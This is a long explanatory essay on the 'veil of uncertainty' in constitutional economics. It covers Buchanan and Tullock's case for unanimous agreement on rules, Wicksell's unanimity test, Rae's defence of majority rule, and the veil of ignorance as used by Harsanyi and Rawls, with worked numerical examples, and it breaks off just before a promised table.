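# The veil of uncertainty: whether not knowing one's future position makes people agree on rules

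## Rules, policies and the problem of unanimous consent

The veil of uncertainty is a term from political economy for people's real inability to predict how a general and lasting rule will affect them. The idea comes from *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), in which the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argued that people who cannot agree on policies may still agree on the rules for making them, because no one can tell in advance whether a given rule will help or hurt them. Scholars have since used the idea to explain how groups come to adopt constitutions and to judge whether the members of a society could have agreed to the one they live under.

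Taxpayers disagree over whether to raise the fuel tax. Those who lose the vote complain but pay, and most of them still accept that the legislature sets taxes by majority vote. Uncertainty would explain this. A commuter knows what a higher fuel tax will cost her this year, but she can hardly know whether thirty years of majority votes on all kinds of taxes will cost her more than they bring her.

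Other explanations fit the same facts, though. People may accept a procedure out of habit, or because any procedure is better than none. In *The Reason of Rules*, Brennan and Buchanan (1985) imagine a small country where some motorists have learned from the French to drive on the right and others from the British to drive on the left. As the roads fill up, all of them gain from settling on one side, and it hardly matters which. These motorists know how the rule will affect them, and they agree anyway. So agreement on a procedure does not prove that uncertainty produced it. If uncertainty is the cause, agreement should weaken as people learn who stands to gain, and researchers can check whether it does.

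### Fixing the rules before the deal

A group makes a constitutional choice when it chooses the rules for its later decisions, and a policy choice when it chooses a particular measure under existing rules. Card players make both kinds of choice. Brennan and Buchanan point out that choosing between stud and draw poker is quite different from deciding, in a game of stud, whether to fold or stay in for another card. No player has a reason to propose before the deal that a flush should beat a full house, but a player who is then dealt a flush has a strong reason to propose it.

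For decades, Buchanan compared political rules to the rules of a game. According to Vanberg (2015), in *Constitutional Political Economy*, he took the comparison from his Chicago teacher Frank Knight and his Virginia colleague Rutledge Vining. Knight argued that players share an interest in the game itself, though their interests in winning it conflict. But Vanberg also notes that each player is tempted to lobby for rules that favour him in particular. In poker, for example, a good bluffer doesn't know what cards he will be dealt, but he knows he bluffs well, so he will want a variant that favours bluffing.

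Outside games, a rule's generality and duration make it hard for people to predict how it will affect them. Brennan and Buchanan describe a dairy farmer who would fight any cut in the support price of milk, since it would almost surely make him poorer, but who might back a rule against political interference with all prices. That rule would end his milk subsidy but also lower the prices he pays for other producers' protected goods, so the net effect on him is hard to work out. A balanced-budget requirement means little if it binds for only one year, and the longer it binds, the less a voter can predict about her own position when it constrains the budget.

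Whether something counts as a rule or a policy depends on who is choosing. When a legislature bans the burning of brush, the ban is a rule for landowners but a policy for the legislators, who chose it under their existing voting procedure. In *Constitutional Economics*, Voigt calls the choice of a constitution a "meta-choice", in which people decide how they will make later decisions.

### Wicksell's test for public spending

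Buchanan and Tullock started from a problem that the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell had left them. In 1896 Wicksell proposed that parliament vote on each spending proposal together with a plan for dividing its cost among taxpayers, and pass the two only if everyone, or nearly everyone, approved. He wanted public finance to have the limited fairness of a shop, where nobody pays more for something than he thinks it is worth. Thomas (2023), in *Knut Wicksell*, quotes his central claim that if an expense is expected to bring more benefit than it costs, there is always a way to divide the cost that all parties can approve.

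Suppose three villagers must agree unanimously to build a bridge that costs 90. It is worth 60 to the miller, 40 to the farmer and 20 to the teacher, or 120 in total. If each pays 30, the teacher loses 10 and votes no. If they instead pay 45, 30 and 15, they gain 15, 10 and 5, and all three can vote yes. Now suppose the bridge is worth only 40 to the miller, 35 to the farmer and nothing to the teacher. The total is 75, so any division of the cost charges someone more than the bridge is worth to them. Wicksell regarded failure to find an acceptable division as the only possible proof that the spending was not worthwhile. Under majority rule with equal shares, the villagers would still build this second bridge. The miller would gain 10 and the farmer 5, but the teacher would lose 30, leaving the village 15 poorer.

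Unanimity rules that out, because anyone who expects to lose can refuse. A proposal can pass only if every voter believes it will leave him at least as well off as before. Economists call a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off a Pareto improvement. Thomas notes that Wicksell expected government to take on more under this rule, not less, because people would stop resisting useful public services once they were certain never to pay more than they had accepted.

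Unanimity guarantees only that no one ends up worse off than before the vote, which is weaker than it sounds. *The Rule of Unanimity*, the seventh chapter of *The Calculus of Consent*, gives the example of a factory whose smoke dirties the houses around it. Buchanan and Tullock propose taxing the householders to compensate the factory's owners for installing equipment against the smoke. Both sides gain, and so could support the scheme, if clean air is worth more to the householders than the equipment costs. But the householders have to pay only because the factory was already smoking when the bargaining began.

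Wicksell thought it absurd to speak of "a just part of an unjust whole" (quoted in Filoso 2026, *The Impossible Unanimity*), and he wanted heavy inheritance taxes to correct the starting distribution. The rich would have voted against those taxes, and under a unanimity rule a single opposing vote would have blocked them. Filoso concludes that Wicksell never found a way to get both a fair starting point and universal consent from the same procedure, which seems right.

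### Why anyone can hold out

A second defect of unanimity is that it can block even measures that would benefit everybody. The first bridge, worth 120 and costing 90, would produce a surplus of 30, but only if the teacher votes for it. She can refuse to pay anything and demand 10 on top, which would give her the whole surplus and leave the miller and the farmer to break even. The miller and the farmer can each make the same calculation, and if any two of the three hold out for the whole surplus, the bridge won't be built. Buchanan and Tullock wrote in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* that each voter has a monopoly of an essential resource, his own consent. In sizeable groups, they thought, the cost of bargaining might approach infinity.

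Bargainers also conceal their true preferences to secure more of the surplus, as Buchanan and Tullock explain in *The Costs of Decision-Making*, so people who would all gain from a deal spend time and effort fighting over its terms. Holding out differs from free riding, which Wicksell also understood. A free rider hopes that others will build the bridge without his money, and Wicksell wrote that a person left to contribute voluntarily would pay "not a brass farthing" (quoted in Shughart and Smith 2020, *The broken bridge of public finance*). Voting on a package of spending and compulsory taxes largely cures free riding, since nobody gets the bridge until everyone is bound to pay the agreed share, but it also lets a holdout demand better terms in exchange for his vote.

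Wicksell's remedy was to require slightly less than unanimity. Shughart and Smith list proposed thresholds of three-quarters, five-sixths and nine-tenths. Buchanan and Tullock cite American towns where owners of 20 per cent of the nearby property could block an exception to the zoning rules, so that in effect 80 per cent had to consent. Getting 80 per cent is far easier than getting 100, because an owner who demands an outrageous price can be left out and a neighbour brought in instead. But the owners left out may lose by the decision. As Shughart and Smith say, only full unanimity ensures that nobody ends up worse off.

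Buchanan took up the problem of unanimous consent from Wicksell, whose book he came across in 1948. The usual story is that he found it by chance, though Shughart and Smith warn that this may be apocryphal. He translated part of it as *A New Principle of Just Taxation* (1958). Full unanimity protects everyone but is nearly unworkable in a large group, while any weaker requirement can work but leaves someone worse off. In 1962, Buchanan and Tullock proposed requiring unanimity for the rules instead of the policies.

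Brennan and Buchanan argue that holding out should be less of a problem when people choose rules, because a rule applies to everybody and a stubborn voter cannot easily demand private terms in exchange for his consent. But a rule that applies to everyone equally need not affect everyone equally. A flat-rate income tax takes the same share of everyone's income but far more money from high earners. The larger hope for unanimous consent is that people will be uncertain how a rule will affect them.

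### A gamble on one's own future

Suppose two people are about to start their careers. One will earn 90,000 a year and the other 10,000, and each is equally likely to get either income, so the average for each is 50,000. How much is this prospect worth to someone who has to live on whichever income they get?

Economists usually answer with expected utility: take the value to the person of each possible outcome, weight it by its probability, and add up. For most people an extra thousand matters less the more they already have, and a simple way to represent that is to let the value of an income be its square root. Then 90,000 has a value of 300 and 10,000 a value of 100, and

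expected utility = ½ × 300 + ½ × 100 = 200.

A sure income of 200², or 40,000, has a value of 200. This is the certainty equivalent, the sure amount a person values as much as the gamble. It is 10,000 less than the average payoff because the person is risk averse, which means they prefer a sure amount to a gamble with the same average payoff. For someone indifferent to risk, the certainty equivalent would be 50,000.

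A rule that pools the two incomes and splits them equally, after deducting 12,000 to run the scheme, would leave each person with 44,000. Before they know who will earn what, both accept it, because 44,000 for certain is better than a gamble worth 40,000 to them. If they vote on the same rule a year later, the high earner votes no because he would lose 46,000. His tastes and the rule have not changed, but he now knows that he is the high earner.

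The agreement can fail if people differ in their attitude to risk or in the odds they assign to their own future incomes. A person indifferent to risk would refuse the rule because 44,000 is less than 50,000; he would need a rule that raised the average. Someone who privately put her chance of the high income at nine in ten would have an expected utility of 280 and a certainty equivalent of 78,400. She would also refuse, even though she dislikes risk as much as her colleague and is still uncertain about her income.

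All of this is a case of risk, because both people know the possible outcomes and their odds. People choosing rules that will last for generations often face deep uncertainty, in which they lack agreed probabilities or even a list of the possible outcomes. For example, the delegates who gave the United States Congress power over commerce among the states in 1787 could not have assigned probabilities to the ways that power would affect airlines. Without probabilities to weight the outcomes, people cannot calculate expected utility, and two sensible people may respond to the same uncertainty quite differently.

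Brennan and Buchanan suggest that genuine uncertainty leads people to avoid arrangements that could end in disaster. Their example is a rule that lets a citizen drawn by lot decide who goes to prison and for how long. They say almost anyone would reject this rule, even though everyone has the same chance of being drawn, and they are probably right. But the odds of being drawn are known exactly, so the example is better evidence about aversion to risk than about how people choose when they cannot state the odds.

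### What the veil hides

Someone voting on a permanent balanced-budget rule may be uncertain about several things. She may not know her future position, such as whether she will mostly pay taxes or mostly rely on the services they fund. She may not know how the rule will work, such as whether it would curb waste or make recessions deeper. Or she may be unsure what is valuable, such as how much the interests of people not yet born should count against those of the living.

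The classic claim concerns only a person's uncertainty about their own future position. Buchanan and Tullock treated disputes about how rules work as differences of opinion, which people can narrow by analysis and discussion, and they took each person's values as given. Two voters who have no idea how they will fare may still disagree about whether a balanced budget deepens recessions, without either arguing from self-interest.

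The veil of uncertainty is the real situation of people who know who they are and what they want but cannot foresee how a general and lasting rule will affect them. The veil of ignorance, best known from the philosopher John Rawls's "original position", is a thought experiment about what people would choose if they did not know who they were in society.

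## Buchanan and Tullock's argument of 1962 and the first objections

In *The Calculus of Consent*, Buchanan and Tullock worked out their claim about uncertainty for one kind of rule, the rule that sets how many votes a decision needs. Brennan and Buchanan introduced the term "veil of uncertainty" when they restated the argument in 1985.

*A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, the book's sixth chapter, contains the core of the argument. A voting rule governs a long series of later decisions, most of which nobody can describe when the group adopts it. A member who is "uncertain as to what his own precise role will be" in those decisions cannot tell whether a rule that lets a coalition get its way easily will help or hurt him. He expects to win sometimes and lose at other times, so he looks for the rule that would best serve a person whose preferences put him on either side more or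 less at random. The other members are in the same position and look for the same thing.

The argument does not require people to become less selfish. In *The Rule of Unanimity* Buchanan and Tullock remark that selfish and altruistic people may behave identically when choosing rules, because both want the rules that are best for the group. The argument also avoids a problem for the welfare economists of the time, who refused to compare one person's utility with another's and so could not evaluate any measure that somebody opposed. A person choosing a rule only has to compare his own gains in the votes he wins with his own losses in the votes he loses.

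A group that votes on its voting rule needs an earlier rule for that vote, another before that, and so on. Buchanan and Tullock stop this regress by assuming that the group chooses its constitution unanimously. Their argument therefore works only if uncertainty leads every member to agree, not just a large majority.

### One loser in three

Suppose the three villagers from the bridge example are deciding whether two votes out of three should be enough to approve a project. The project they have in mind would benefit two of them by 2 each and cost the third 6, leaving the village 2 poorer. If everyone knows that the teacher will be the loser, the miller and the farmer will support the two-vote rule because it lets them pass the project, and the teacher will oppose the rule.

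Now suppose nobody knows who the loser will be, and each villager has a one-in-three chance. For each of them,

expected value = ⅔ × 2 + ⅓ × (−6) = −⅔.

All three now reject the rule and insist on unanimity, which lets the loser refuse. The project is as wasteful as before, but each villager now takes into account that he might be the one who loses 6.

The villagers can know that their chances of losing differ, within limits, and still agree to reject the rule. A villager who puts his own chance of being the loser at p expects to gain 2(1 − p) − 6p, or 2 − 8p, which is positive whenever p is below ¼. A miller who puts his chance at 30 per cent still rejects the rule, though he knows he is somewhat safer than average. At 20 per cent he supports it. For all three to reject it, none may have a chance below a quarter, so one villager's chance could be as high as a half.

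Those limits depend on how wasteful the project is. If the loser would lose 12, even a villager with a one-in-six chance of losing would reject it. If the loss were only 4.50, the village would be 0.50 poorer, and anyone with less than about a 31 per cent chance of losing would want the project. That is barely less than one in three, so a slight hint about who would lose would end the agreement. Uncertainty therefore makes people more likely to agree to reject rules that permit gross waste than rules that permit a little.

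The example has only one project, while a real rule covers many. Over twelve such projects, a villager who loses in four, his fair share, gains 16 from the other eight and loses 24. Suppose the miller knows he is safe in the first two but has a one-in-three chance of losing in each of the other ten. He expects to gain 4 and then lose about 6.7, so he still wants protection. If he knew he was safe in the first four, he would expect to gain 8 and then lose about 5.3, and would vote against it. A lasting rule can therefore bring people to agree even when they can see their immediate prospects clearly. This works less well with impatient people, because Buchanan and Tullock measure costs by their present value, and anyone who discounts the later projects heavily will give more weight to the early, safe ones.

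### People who can see which side they will be on

Buchanan and Tullock believed that a group discussing its constitution would probably always face enough uncertainty. To support this, they listed the conditions under which someone could gain by pushing for a partisan rule. He would have to foresee the kinds of issue that would arise and know how some of them would turn out under the best general rule. He would have to dislike those results and know of another rule that would bring better ones. The change would have to gain him more on those issues than it lost him on all the others. Finally, everyone else would have to accept his rule.

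Buchanan and Tullock granted that people may often foresee some issues and know which rule would suit them. But they argued that a person would have to be nearly omniscient to add up a rule's effects over every future issue, and that the other members would refuse a rule designed against them. That refusal stops the partisan from getting his own rule, but it doesn't secure agreement, because the unanimity requirement also lets him block the general rule. If the miller puts his chance of losing at one in five, his neighbours can block the majority rule he prefers and he can block the unanimity rule they prefer, which leaves the village without any rule. In a note to *The Rule of Unanimity*, Buchanan and Tullock also concede that sharp differences between people's utility functions could prevent agreement on a constitution, as differing attitudes to risk could in the example of the two careers.

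Buchanan and Tullock also stated the most important exception themselves. People must come to the constitution as "equals", meaning that they accept their differences without rancour and that none of those differences offers a predictable basis for a permanent coalition. A dominant group that expects to stay dominant has no economic reason to give the others an equal part in government. Buchanan and Tullock concluded that their analysis had little relevance to a society sharply divided by class, race, religion or ethnicity, where one coalition already held a clear advantage. In the village, if the teacher loses every time, twelve projects bring the miller and the farmer 24 each and cost her 72, and adding more projects no longer evens out the gains and losses.

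They then cautioned against overstating the exception. As long as people can move between groups, they argued, coalitions will tend to be temporary, and the theory fails completely only for groups that "do not effectively form a 'society'". This comes close to defining a society as a group in which the argument works, which would prevent any divided country from being a counterexample. The point about mobility is much better because one can check it. On the figures above, a member of today's majority must expect to lose at least a quarter of the time before he will want the protection that the minority wants.

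### How many must agree

Members who are uncertain enough to look for a rule that suits a randomly placed member still have to decide how many votes a proposal should need. Buchanan and Tullock argue that each member adds two costs and picks the rule with the lowest total. External costs are what he expects to lose from collective decisions that go against him. Decision costs are the time and effort he expects to spend on bargaining and reaching decisions.

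External costs are highest when any one member can commit the whole group to action. Buchanan and Tullock imagine a town that pays for its roads from a property tax and lets any resident order repairs to his own street. If a repair costs 1,000 and a hundred households share the bill equally, a resident pays 10 and will order any repair worth more than 10 to him. His neighbours do the same, and the town spends far too much on its streets. A road commissioner with sole power to order repairs would cost the average taxpayer less than a hundred residents who can each order them. If every repair needs the support of two residents, fewer go ahead against a given taxpayer's wishes, and the number keeps falling as the requirement rises. Under unanimity, a taxpayer can veto whatever would harm him, so his external costs are zero.

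Decision costs, by contrast, rise as the required majority grows, slowly at first and then steeply, because near unanimity almost every member can hold out for a better deal. They also rise with the size of the group, since a simple majority takes 51 people out of 100 voters but 501 out of 1,000. Buchanan and Tullock therefore wanted people to organise collective activities in the smallest units that still included most of those affected.

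Here are made-up figures for one member of a group of five.

| Votes needed | External costs | Decision costs | Total | Total if external costs double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 0 | 40 | 80 |
| 2 | 26 | 2 | 28 | 54 |
| 3 | 14 | 5 | 19 | 33 |
| 4 | 6 | 14 | 20 | 26 |
| 5 | 0 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

The best rule for this member requires three votes. Requiring a fourth would save her 8 in external costs but add 9 in decision costs. If external costs double, the fourth vote saves 16 and still adds 9, so she prefers a rule requiring four. She still would not choose unanimity, because the fifth vote would save 12 but add 16.

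Buchanan and Tullock expected people to demand something close to unanimity for decisions that could strip them of property or other established rights, because the external costs of such decisions are high. Decisions about schooling, fire safety or clearing mosquito ponds can do each person less harm, so fewer votes are enough. A sensible person therefore wants several decision rules, which is what Buchanan and Tullock meant by saying that it is rational to have a constitution. He may also accept a lower voting requirement if laws have to be general, or if the users of a service pay for it, since a member who loses the vote then has less to fear.

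The same sums show when people should leave a matter out of politics. Suppose private arrangements for some activity would cost the member in the table 22. She gains from handing it to the group if the rule requires three votes, which costs her 19, or four, which costs her 20. She loses under any other rule. If external costs double, even the best rule costs her 26, so she prefers private arrangements.

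In a divided society both costs are high, because people find it harder to agree and have more to fear from decisions made without them. Buchanan and Tullock concluded that such a society should do less collectively. Sweden, with its fairly uniform population, could reasonably give its government tasks that India, Switzerland or the United States should leave to private action. This advice assumes that private arrangements treat the weaker groups tolerably well, and in a bitterly divided country they may not.

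The table describes one person's expectations, and the argument holds only if everyone's tables look much alike. A member who was sure of always being on the winning side would enter zeros in the column of external costs and would want a single vote to be enough for a decision. Uncertainty makes such a member's expected external costs resemble everyone else's.

### The case for simple majority

Nothing in the two curves singles out the halfway point. Buchanan and Tullock saw little reason to prefer 51 per cent to 49, and said that anyone who thought simple majority special should show that one of the curves had a kink in the middle. The political scientist Douglas Rae found a different way to single out simple majority in *Decision-Rules and Individual Values in Constitutional Choice* (1969).

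Rae imagined a committee member, whom he called Ego, choosing how many votes a proposal should need to pass. Ego does not know what proposals will come up. Every member, including Ego, is as likely to favour a proposal as to oppose it, and each decides independently. The committee may reject a proposal Ego supports or adopt one she opposes. Rae treated these two outcomes as equally bad and looked for the rule under which they would happen least often.

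In a committee of three, Ego is disappointed under majority rule only when both of the others disagree with her, and the chance of that is ½ × ½ = ¼. Under unanimity she can block any proposal she opposes, but she is disappointed when she wants a proposal and at least one of the others votes no. The chance of that is ½ × ¾ = ⅜. If any one member can act for all, she is disappointed when she opposes a proposal and at least one of the others supports it, and the chance is again ⅜. Rae excluded the case in which all three vote no, which changes ¼ to 2/7 and ⅜ to 3/7 but keeps their order. With five members the chance is 5/16 under simple majority and 15/32, or nearly ½, under unanimity.

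This is because majority rule never disappoints more than half the members in a single vote. A stricter rule lets a minority block a proposal that most members support, and a looser rule lets a minority pass one that most oppose. Ego is equally likely to be any of the members, so the rule that disappoints the fewest of them also gives her the smallest chance of disappointment. Michael Taylor (1969), in *Proof of a theorem on majority rule*, proved that for a committee of any size, no other number of required votes does better.

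Rae and Taylor accepted the uncertainty that Buchanan and Tullock had described. Their Ego knows even less about her future than a member of the original constitutional meeting, yet she chooses simple majority. The two sides disagree about what to count. Buchanan and Tullock said that external costs vanish under unanimity because nobody can impose a measure on an unwilling member. They recognised that a group can lose by failing to act, but they counted most of that loss under decision costs, as bargains never struck. Rae counts a blocked proposal as heavily as an imposed one, so unanimity does badly even before time spent bargaining is included. His tally also gives the status quo no special protection, and Rae (1975) later extended this into an attack on unanimous consent as an ideal.

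Rae returns to the problem of fixed sides in a footnote. In a committee of five that decides by majority, members who vote independently get their way 11 times in 16. If three of them agree to settle each question among themselves and then vote as a bloc, they get their way 12 times in 16, and the two outsiders 8 times in 16. So members with no shared interests still have a reason to form a lasting coalition, and once they do, the assumption of independent votes no longer holds.

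### When the outvoted care more

Buchanan and Tullock had partly anticipated this. In *The Structure of the Models*, the ninth chapter of their book, they take a hundred voters, of whom 51 favour a law and 49 oppose it, and suppose that each would give up his preference for $100. The law then brings benefits of $5,100 and losses of $4,900. Majority rule passes it, while a rule requiring 53 votes would block it and forgo the net gain of $200. They wrote that if people felt equally strongly about everything, simple majority would tend to be the cheapest rule. Rae cited the passage and remarked that they had not strictly demonstrated the claim.

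They thought the assumption that everyone feels equally strongly was far too special. If each of the 49 opponents minded the law as much as losing $150, their losses would total $7,350 and majority rule would pass a harmful law. Rae had set this problem aside because he considered it intractable, but its effect on the committee of three is easy to work out. Under majority rule, Ego has a one-in-eight chance of missing a proposal she wants and the same chance of suffering one she opposes. Under unanimity, she has a three-in-eight chance of missing one she wants and no chance of suffering one she opposes. If suffering an unwanted measure is w times as bad as missing a wanted one, her expected loss is (1 + w)/8 under majority rule and 3/8 under unanimity, so unanimity is better for her when w is greater than 2. In the village project, a loser lost 6 and a winner gained 2, so w was 3 and the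 villagers were right to insist on unanimity.

Rae saw that a conservative might weigh unwanted change more heavily than unwanted stability. Which of the two is worse must depend on the subject. Most people would rather miss a new park than lose their house, but someone who lives under an unjust law may think blocking reform does more harm, and would then want the share of votes required for change to be below half.

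Schmitz and Tröger (2010), in *The (Sub-)Optimality of the Majority Rule*, argue that majority rule can be best even when people feel strongly about some questions and weakly about others. They analysed groups choosing between two options, where no member knows beforehand which he will prefer or how strongly. They looked for rules that give nobody a reason to misstate his preference, whatever the others do. Such a rule can respond only to how many people prefer each option, because everyone would exaggerate if it also gave weight to how strongly people said they felt. Among these rules, majority rule is best for every member if preferences are independent of one another or tend to move in the same direction, as they might when a military threat makes everyone keener on defence spending.

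Majority rule can fail when the minority tends to care more about the outcome. Suppose two people would each gain 2 from getting their way, while a third, who disagrees with them, would gain 6. Following the majority yields a total of 4, following the minority yields 6, and tossing a coin yields 5 on average. A rule that let the smaller side win would tempt people to vote against their own preference, but a coin toss would not. If narrow votes usually look like this one, everyone can expect to gain more, before knowing which side they will be on, from a rule that draws lots unless the majority is large. The reply to Rae therefore requires that outvoted people regularly care the most, not just that people's feelings differ in strength. Buchanan and Tullock partly acknowledged this in *The Structure of the Models*, where they allowed that assuming equal feeling does little harm when differences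 in strength are spread at random.

### Paying and trading for votes

Buchanan and Tullock also answered that if members can pay each other, the voting rule hardly affects which measures pass. Under unanimity, the 51 supporters of the law could pay the 49 opponents $4,900 and still be $200 better off. If any one person could order the measure and 51 people opposed it, those 51 could pay the other 49 not to order it. The rule would determine who pays whom. But this calculation leaves out the time and effort needed to reach a bargain, which is what makes unanimity so hard to use.

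Open payment for votes is usually illegal, so members trade votes instead. Rae's model has no such trades, because each proposal stands alone and members vote sincerely. In *Simple Majority Voting*, Buchanan and Tullock had already criticized other voting theorists for considering issues one at a time, arguing that a rule can only be judged by its results over a series of issues.

Suppose a village consists of a miller who wants a road to his mill, a farmer who wants a drain for his field, and a teacher. Each project would bring the man who wants it 10 and cost the other two villagers 2 each. Both projects fail by two votes to one, although each would leave the village 6 better off. If the miller and the farmer promise each other their votes, both projects pass, and each man ends up 8 ahead while the teacher loses 4. Trading therefore lets people who care a great deal win votes they would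 otherwise lose. But if each project cost the teacher 10 instead of 2, the two men would still make the trade, and she would lose 20, more than they gained together. Vote trading shows that Rae's model omits something important, but not that majority rule serves an uncertain member well, because she may turn out to be the teacher.

Where members can neither pay nor trade, Buchanan and Tullock would accept simple majority on three conditions. There must be many questions on which feelings are about equally strong, so that wins and losses cancel out. Each member must be fairly confident that he will not be in the minority more often than others. And the constitution must have a way to separate these questions from those that threaten a minority with serious harm. They believed that a legislature with two properly designed chambers would separate them automatically.

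Decision costs rise with the number of votes needed, so adding them to Rae's model cannot restore unanimity as the best rule. They can only push the best rule down, to simple majority or below it. The kink that Buchanan and Tullock had challenged others to find might stop it falling below simple majority. The public choice scholar Dennis Mueller proposed one in 2003, as Dougherty, Edward and Ragan (2013) recount in *The Value of Formalism*. If 40 votes out of 100 are enough, 43 members can pass a tax for street repairs and 45 others can then repeal it. Decision costs would therefore jump at any requirement of half the votes or fewer, which would usually make simple majority the best rule. Dougherty and colleagues answer that some rules below half cannot produce such reversals. For example, four of the nine justices of the United States Supreme Court can agree to hear a case, and the other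 five cannot then undo that decision.

### Formal versions of the two curves

Buchanan and Tullock drew their curves by hand and gave no equations for how proposals arise or pass. Later economists supplied equations, and their results depend a good deal on the purpose they assign to the rule. Joel Guttman (1998), in *Unanimity and majority rule*, argued for judging voting rules by the Kaldor-Hicks criterion, which approves a change if the winners gain more than the losers lose, whether or not anyone pays compensation. A project that brings two villagers 4 each and costs the third 6 meets this criterion, but the loser would veto it under unanimity. If the villagers did not know which position they would hold and had an equal chance of each, a villager who is indifferent to risk would want exactly those projects that meet the criterion, because his expected gain is one-third of the village's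 total gain, here ⅔.

Villagers who dislike risk may prefer a rule closer to unanimity. Parisi and Klick (2001), in *The Disunity of Unanimity*, consider three people who will repeatedly divide a fixed sum. Suppose the sum is 90 and each person values money by its square root, as in the earlier example of the two careers. Under a dictator drawn by lot, each has one chance in three of getting all 90, which is worth as much to him as a sure 10. Under majority rule, two people will share the money and shut out the third, so each has two chances in three of getting 45, which is worth a sure 20. Under unanimity, each can insist on 30. The average share is 30 in all three cases, and only the risk differs. Majority rule would become better than unanimity if unanimous bargaining used up more than 10 of each person's share. In *The Differential Calculus of Consent* (2002), Parisi and Klick add that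 stricter voting requirements reduce free riding within a coalition and so increase the gains from political bargains, which also makes the best rule closer to unanimity than Buchanan and Tullock had thought.

The political scientist Keith Dougherty and the mathematician Julian Edward rebuilt both curves from probabilities in *The Pareto Efficiency and Expected Costs of k-Majority Rules* (2004) and in their book *The Calculus of Consent and Constitutional Design* (2011). They found that a proposal's chance of passing falls suddenly rather than steadily as more votes are required. With a hundred voters who are each as likely to favour a proposal as to oppose it, the proposal almost surely passes if it needs few votes and almost surely fails if it needs many. External costs fall in the same way. In one of their cases, these costs are practically zero for every requirement from 70 votes to 100,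 so even someone who cares only about protection from them has little reason to prefer unanimity to a 70-vote requirement.

They and Robi Ragan then tested directly what uncertainty contributes by asking how the choice changes when a member can guess which group he will belong to. They simulated a hundred voters, of whom 35 tended to lose from the proposal, 30 tended to break even, and 35 tended to gain. If a proposal failed, a somewhat more popular version followed in the next round, and every round took a little of each member's time. When proposals improved slowly, the best requirement was 82 votes for a typical member and 88 for a member of the group that fared worst. When they improved quickly, it was 95 and 99. Dougherty and colleagues were surprised at how little it mattered whether a person took the view of a typical member or of a likely loser.

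They also found a case in which stricter requirements do harm. If each new version of a proposal helps half the voters at the expense of the other half, requiring between 40 and 50 votes makes the assembly keep revising until it reaches a version that hurts the losers badly. A lower requirement would have passed an earlier, milder version. The best rule in this case requires 37 votes or fewer. Buchanan and Tullock had assumed that external costs fall whenever more people must agree, which holds in most of the simulations but not when delay makes the proposals worse.

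Members of the group that gained most wanted a quite different rule from the rest. In the simulations where proposals improved for everyone, they expected hardly any external costs under any rule, so they cared only about saving time and were equally happy with any requirement up to about 60 votes. A typical member wanted 82 or 95. Likely losers and typical members could probably have settled their small difference without a veil. Uncertainty is needed to get the likely winners to agree, because they will accept a strict requirement only if they can imagine being outvoted.

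## Harsanyi, Rawls and what people choose behind a veil of ignorance

Even a voter who expects to win can ask what he would choose if he knew nothing about himself. Several writers used that question to judge whether a society is just, and for that purpose the ignorance could be imaginary.

The economist William Vickrey published the idea first, in a 1945 article on measuring utility by people's reactions to risk. He imagined someone choosing which of several economies to join, knowing how each distributes income but having an equal chance of landing in any member's position. The newcomer therefore compares income distributions as a gambler compares lotteries. If he maximises expected utility, he picks the distribution that gives a population of fixed size the highest total utility. John Harsanyi, also an economist, published the same idea in a short note in 1953. According to Daskal's *Original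 Position Models, Trade-offs and Continuity* (2015), Harsanyi later said he had reached it independently.

### An equal chance of being anyone

Harsanyi used the idea to separate moral judgments from personal preferences. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, describes a man who prefers capitalism because he is a wealthy capitalist and would be at best a minor official under socialism. That is a personal preference. The man would be making a moral judgment if he chose between the two systems as though he had the same chance of being anyone in either of them. In a society of n people, each position then has a probability of 1/n, and

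expected utility = (1/n) × (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ),

where u₁ is the utility of the first person, u₂ that of the second, and so on. The right-hand side is simply the average utility of the society's members. Someone who cares only about himself, but does not know who he will be, thus ranks societies exactly as a utilitarian would.

In this formula u₁ is the first person's utility as that person experiences it. A college deciding whether it is fair to serve fish every day in a dormitory has to consider the students' tastes, not the dean's. Harsanyi therefore has to compare how much different people gain, which the welfare economists of Buchanan and Tullock's time refused to do. He thought such comparisons made sense because the same psychological laws govern everyone's preferences. A man with his neighbour's biology and life history would presumably have his neighbour's utility function too. Harsanyi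 conceded that people often get the comparisons wrong.

In 1955 Harsanyi added a second argument that needs no veil. He assumed that each member's preferences and the judgment of what is best for society all obey the axioms of expected utility, and that society is indifferent between two options whenever every member is. It follows that the social judgment must rank options by a weighted sum of the members' utilities.

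Rawls's objection to both arguments was that utilities inferred from gambles mostly reflect people's attitudes to gambling, which have no moral importance. Harsanyi replied with the case of a man who pays $5 for one chance in a thousand of winning $1,000. The purchase shows that he values the $1,000 at least a thousand times as much as the $5, perhaps because he badly needs something that costs that much. But he may also have bought the ticket because he enjoys the draw, and the purchase alone doesn't reveal his reason. The economist Amartya Sen and others later developed this kind of doubt into what Daskal's notes call the standard objection to Harsanyi.

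### Rawls's refusal to use probabilities

John Rawls first published his version in 1957 and worked it out fully in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). People in his original position decide once and for all which principles will govern their society's main institutions. None of them knows his class, his social status or his natural abilities. Unlike Harsanyi's chooser, they also don't know their chances of ending up in any particular position. Rawls argued that they would first secure equal basic liberties for everyone and then adopt the difference principle, which allows inequalities of income and wealth only if these make the worst-off people better off than they would otherwise be.

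People would choose the difference principle if they followed maximin, picking the society whose worst position is best. Rawls thought maximin reasonable under three conditions, though not for everyday decisions. First, the people choosing have no sound basis for estimating probabilities. Second, the cautious option guarantees them a satisfactory life, so they care little about getting more. Third, the other options could leave them in a position they could hardly accept. He believed the original position met all three.

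Rawls conceded, on the first condition, that people in complete ignorance should treat every possibility as equally likely if they had to use probabilities. But he thought that a probability should rest on evidence, and people in the original position have no evidence about which social positions are common in their society. They are also choosing for their descendants, and Rawls thought a guarantee against the worst outcome would be easier to justify to those descendants than a bet on probabilities that had no evidence behind them.

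### One veil, two choices

Suppose two societies each have three groups of equal size, and a newcomer is equally likely to join any of them. Annual incomes in the three groups, in thousands, are 30, 20 and 4 in society X and 12, 11 and 10 in society Y. Someone indifferent to risk compares the averages, 18 and 11, and chooses X. Someone who follows maximin compares the lowest incomes, 4 and 10, and chooses Y.

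People who maximise expected utility can also end up on different sides. One common way to represent risk aversion is to let the utility of an income c be its logarithm. A more cautious person might have the utility −1/c. For that person, a rise from 4 to 5 is worth more than a rise from 20 to any income, however large. In X, the cautious person's expected utility is

−⅓ × (1/30 + 1/20 + 1/4) = −1/9,

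which is also the utility of a sure income of 9. The table gives the certainty equivalents for both people, along with the average and the lowest payoffs.

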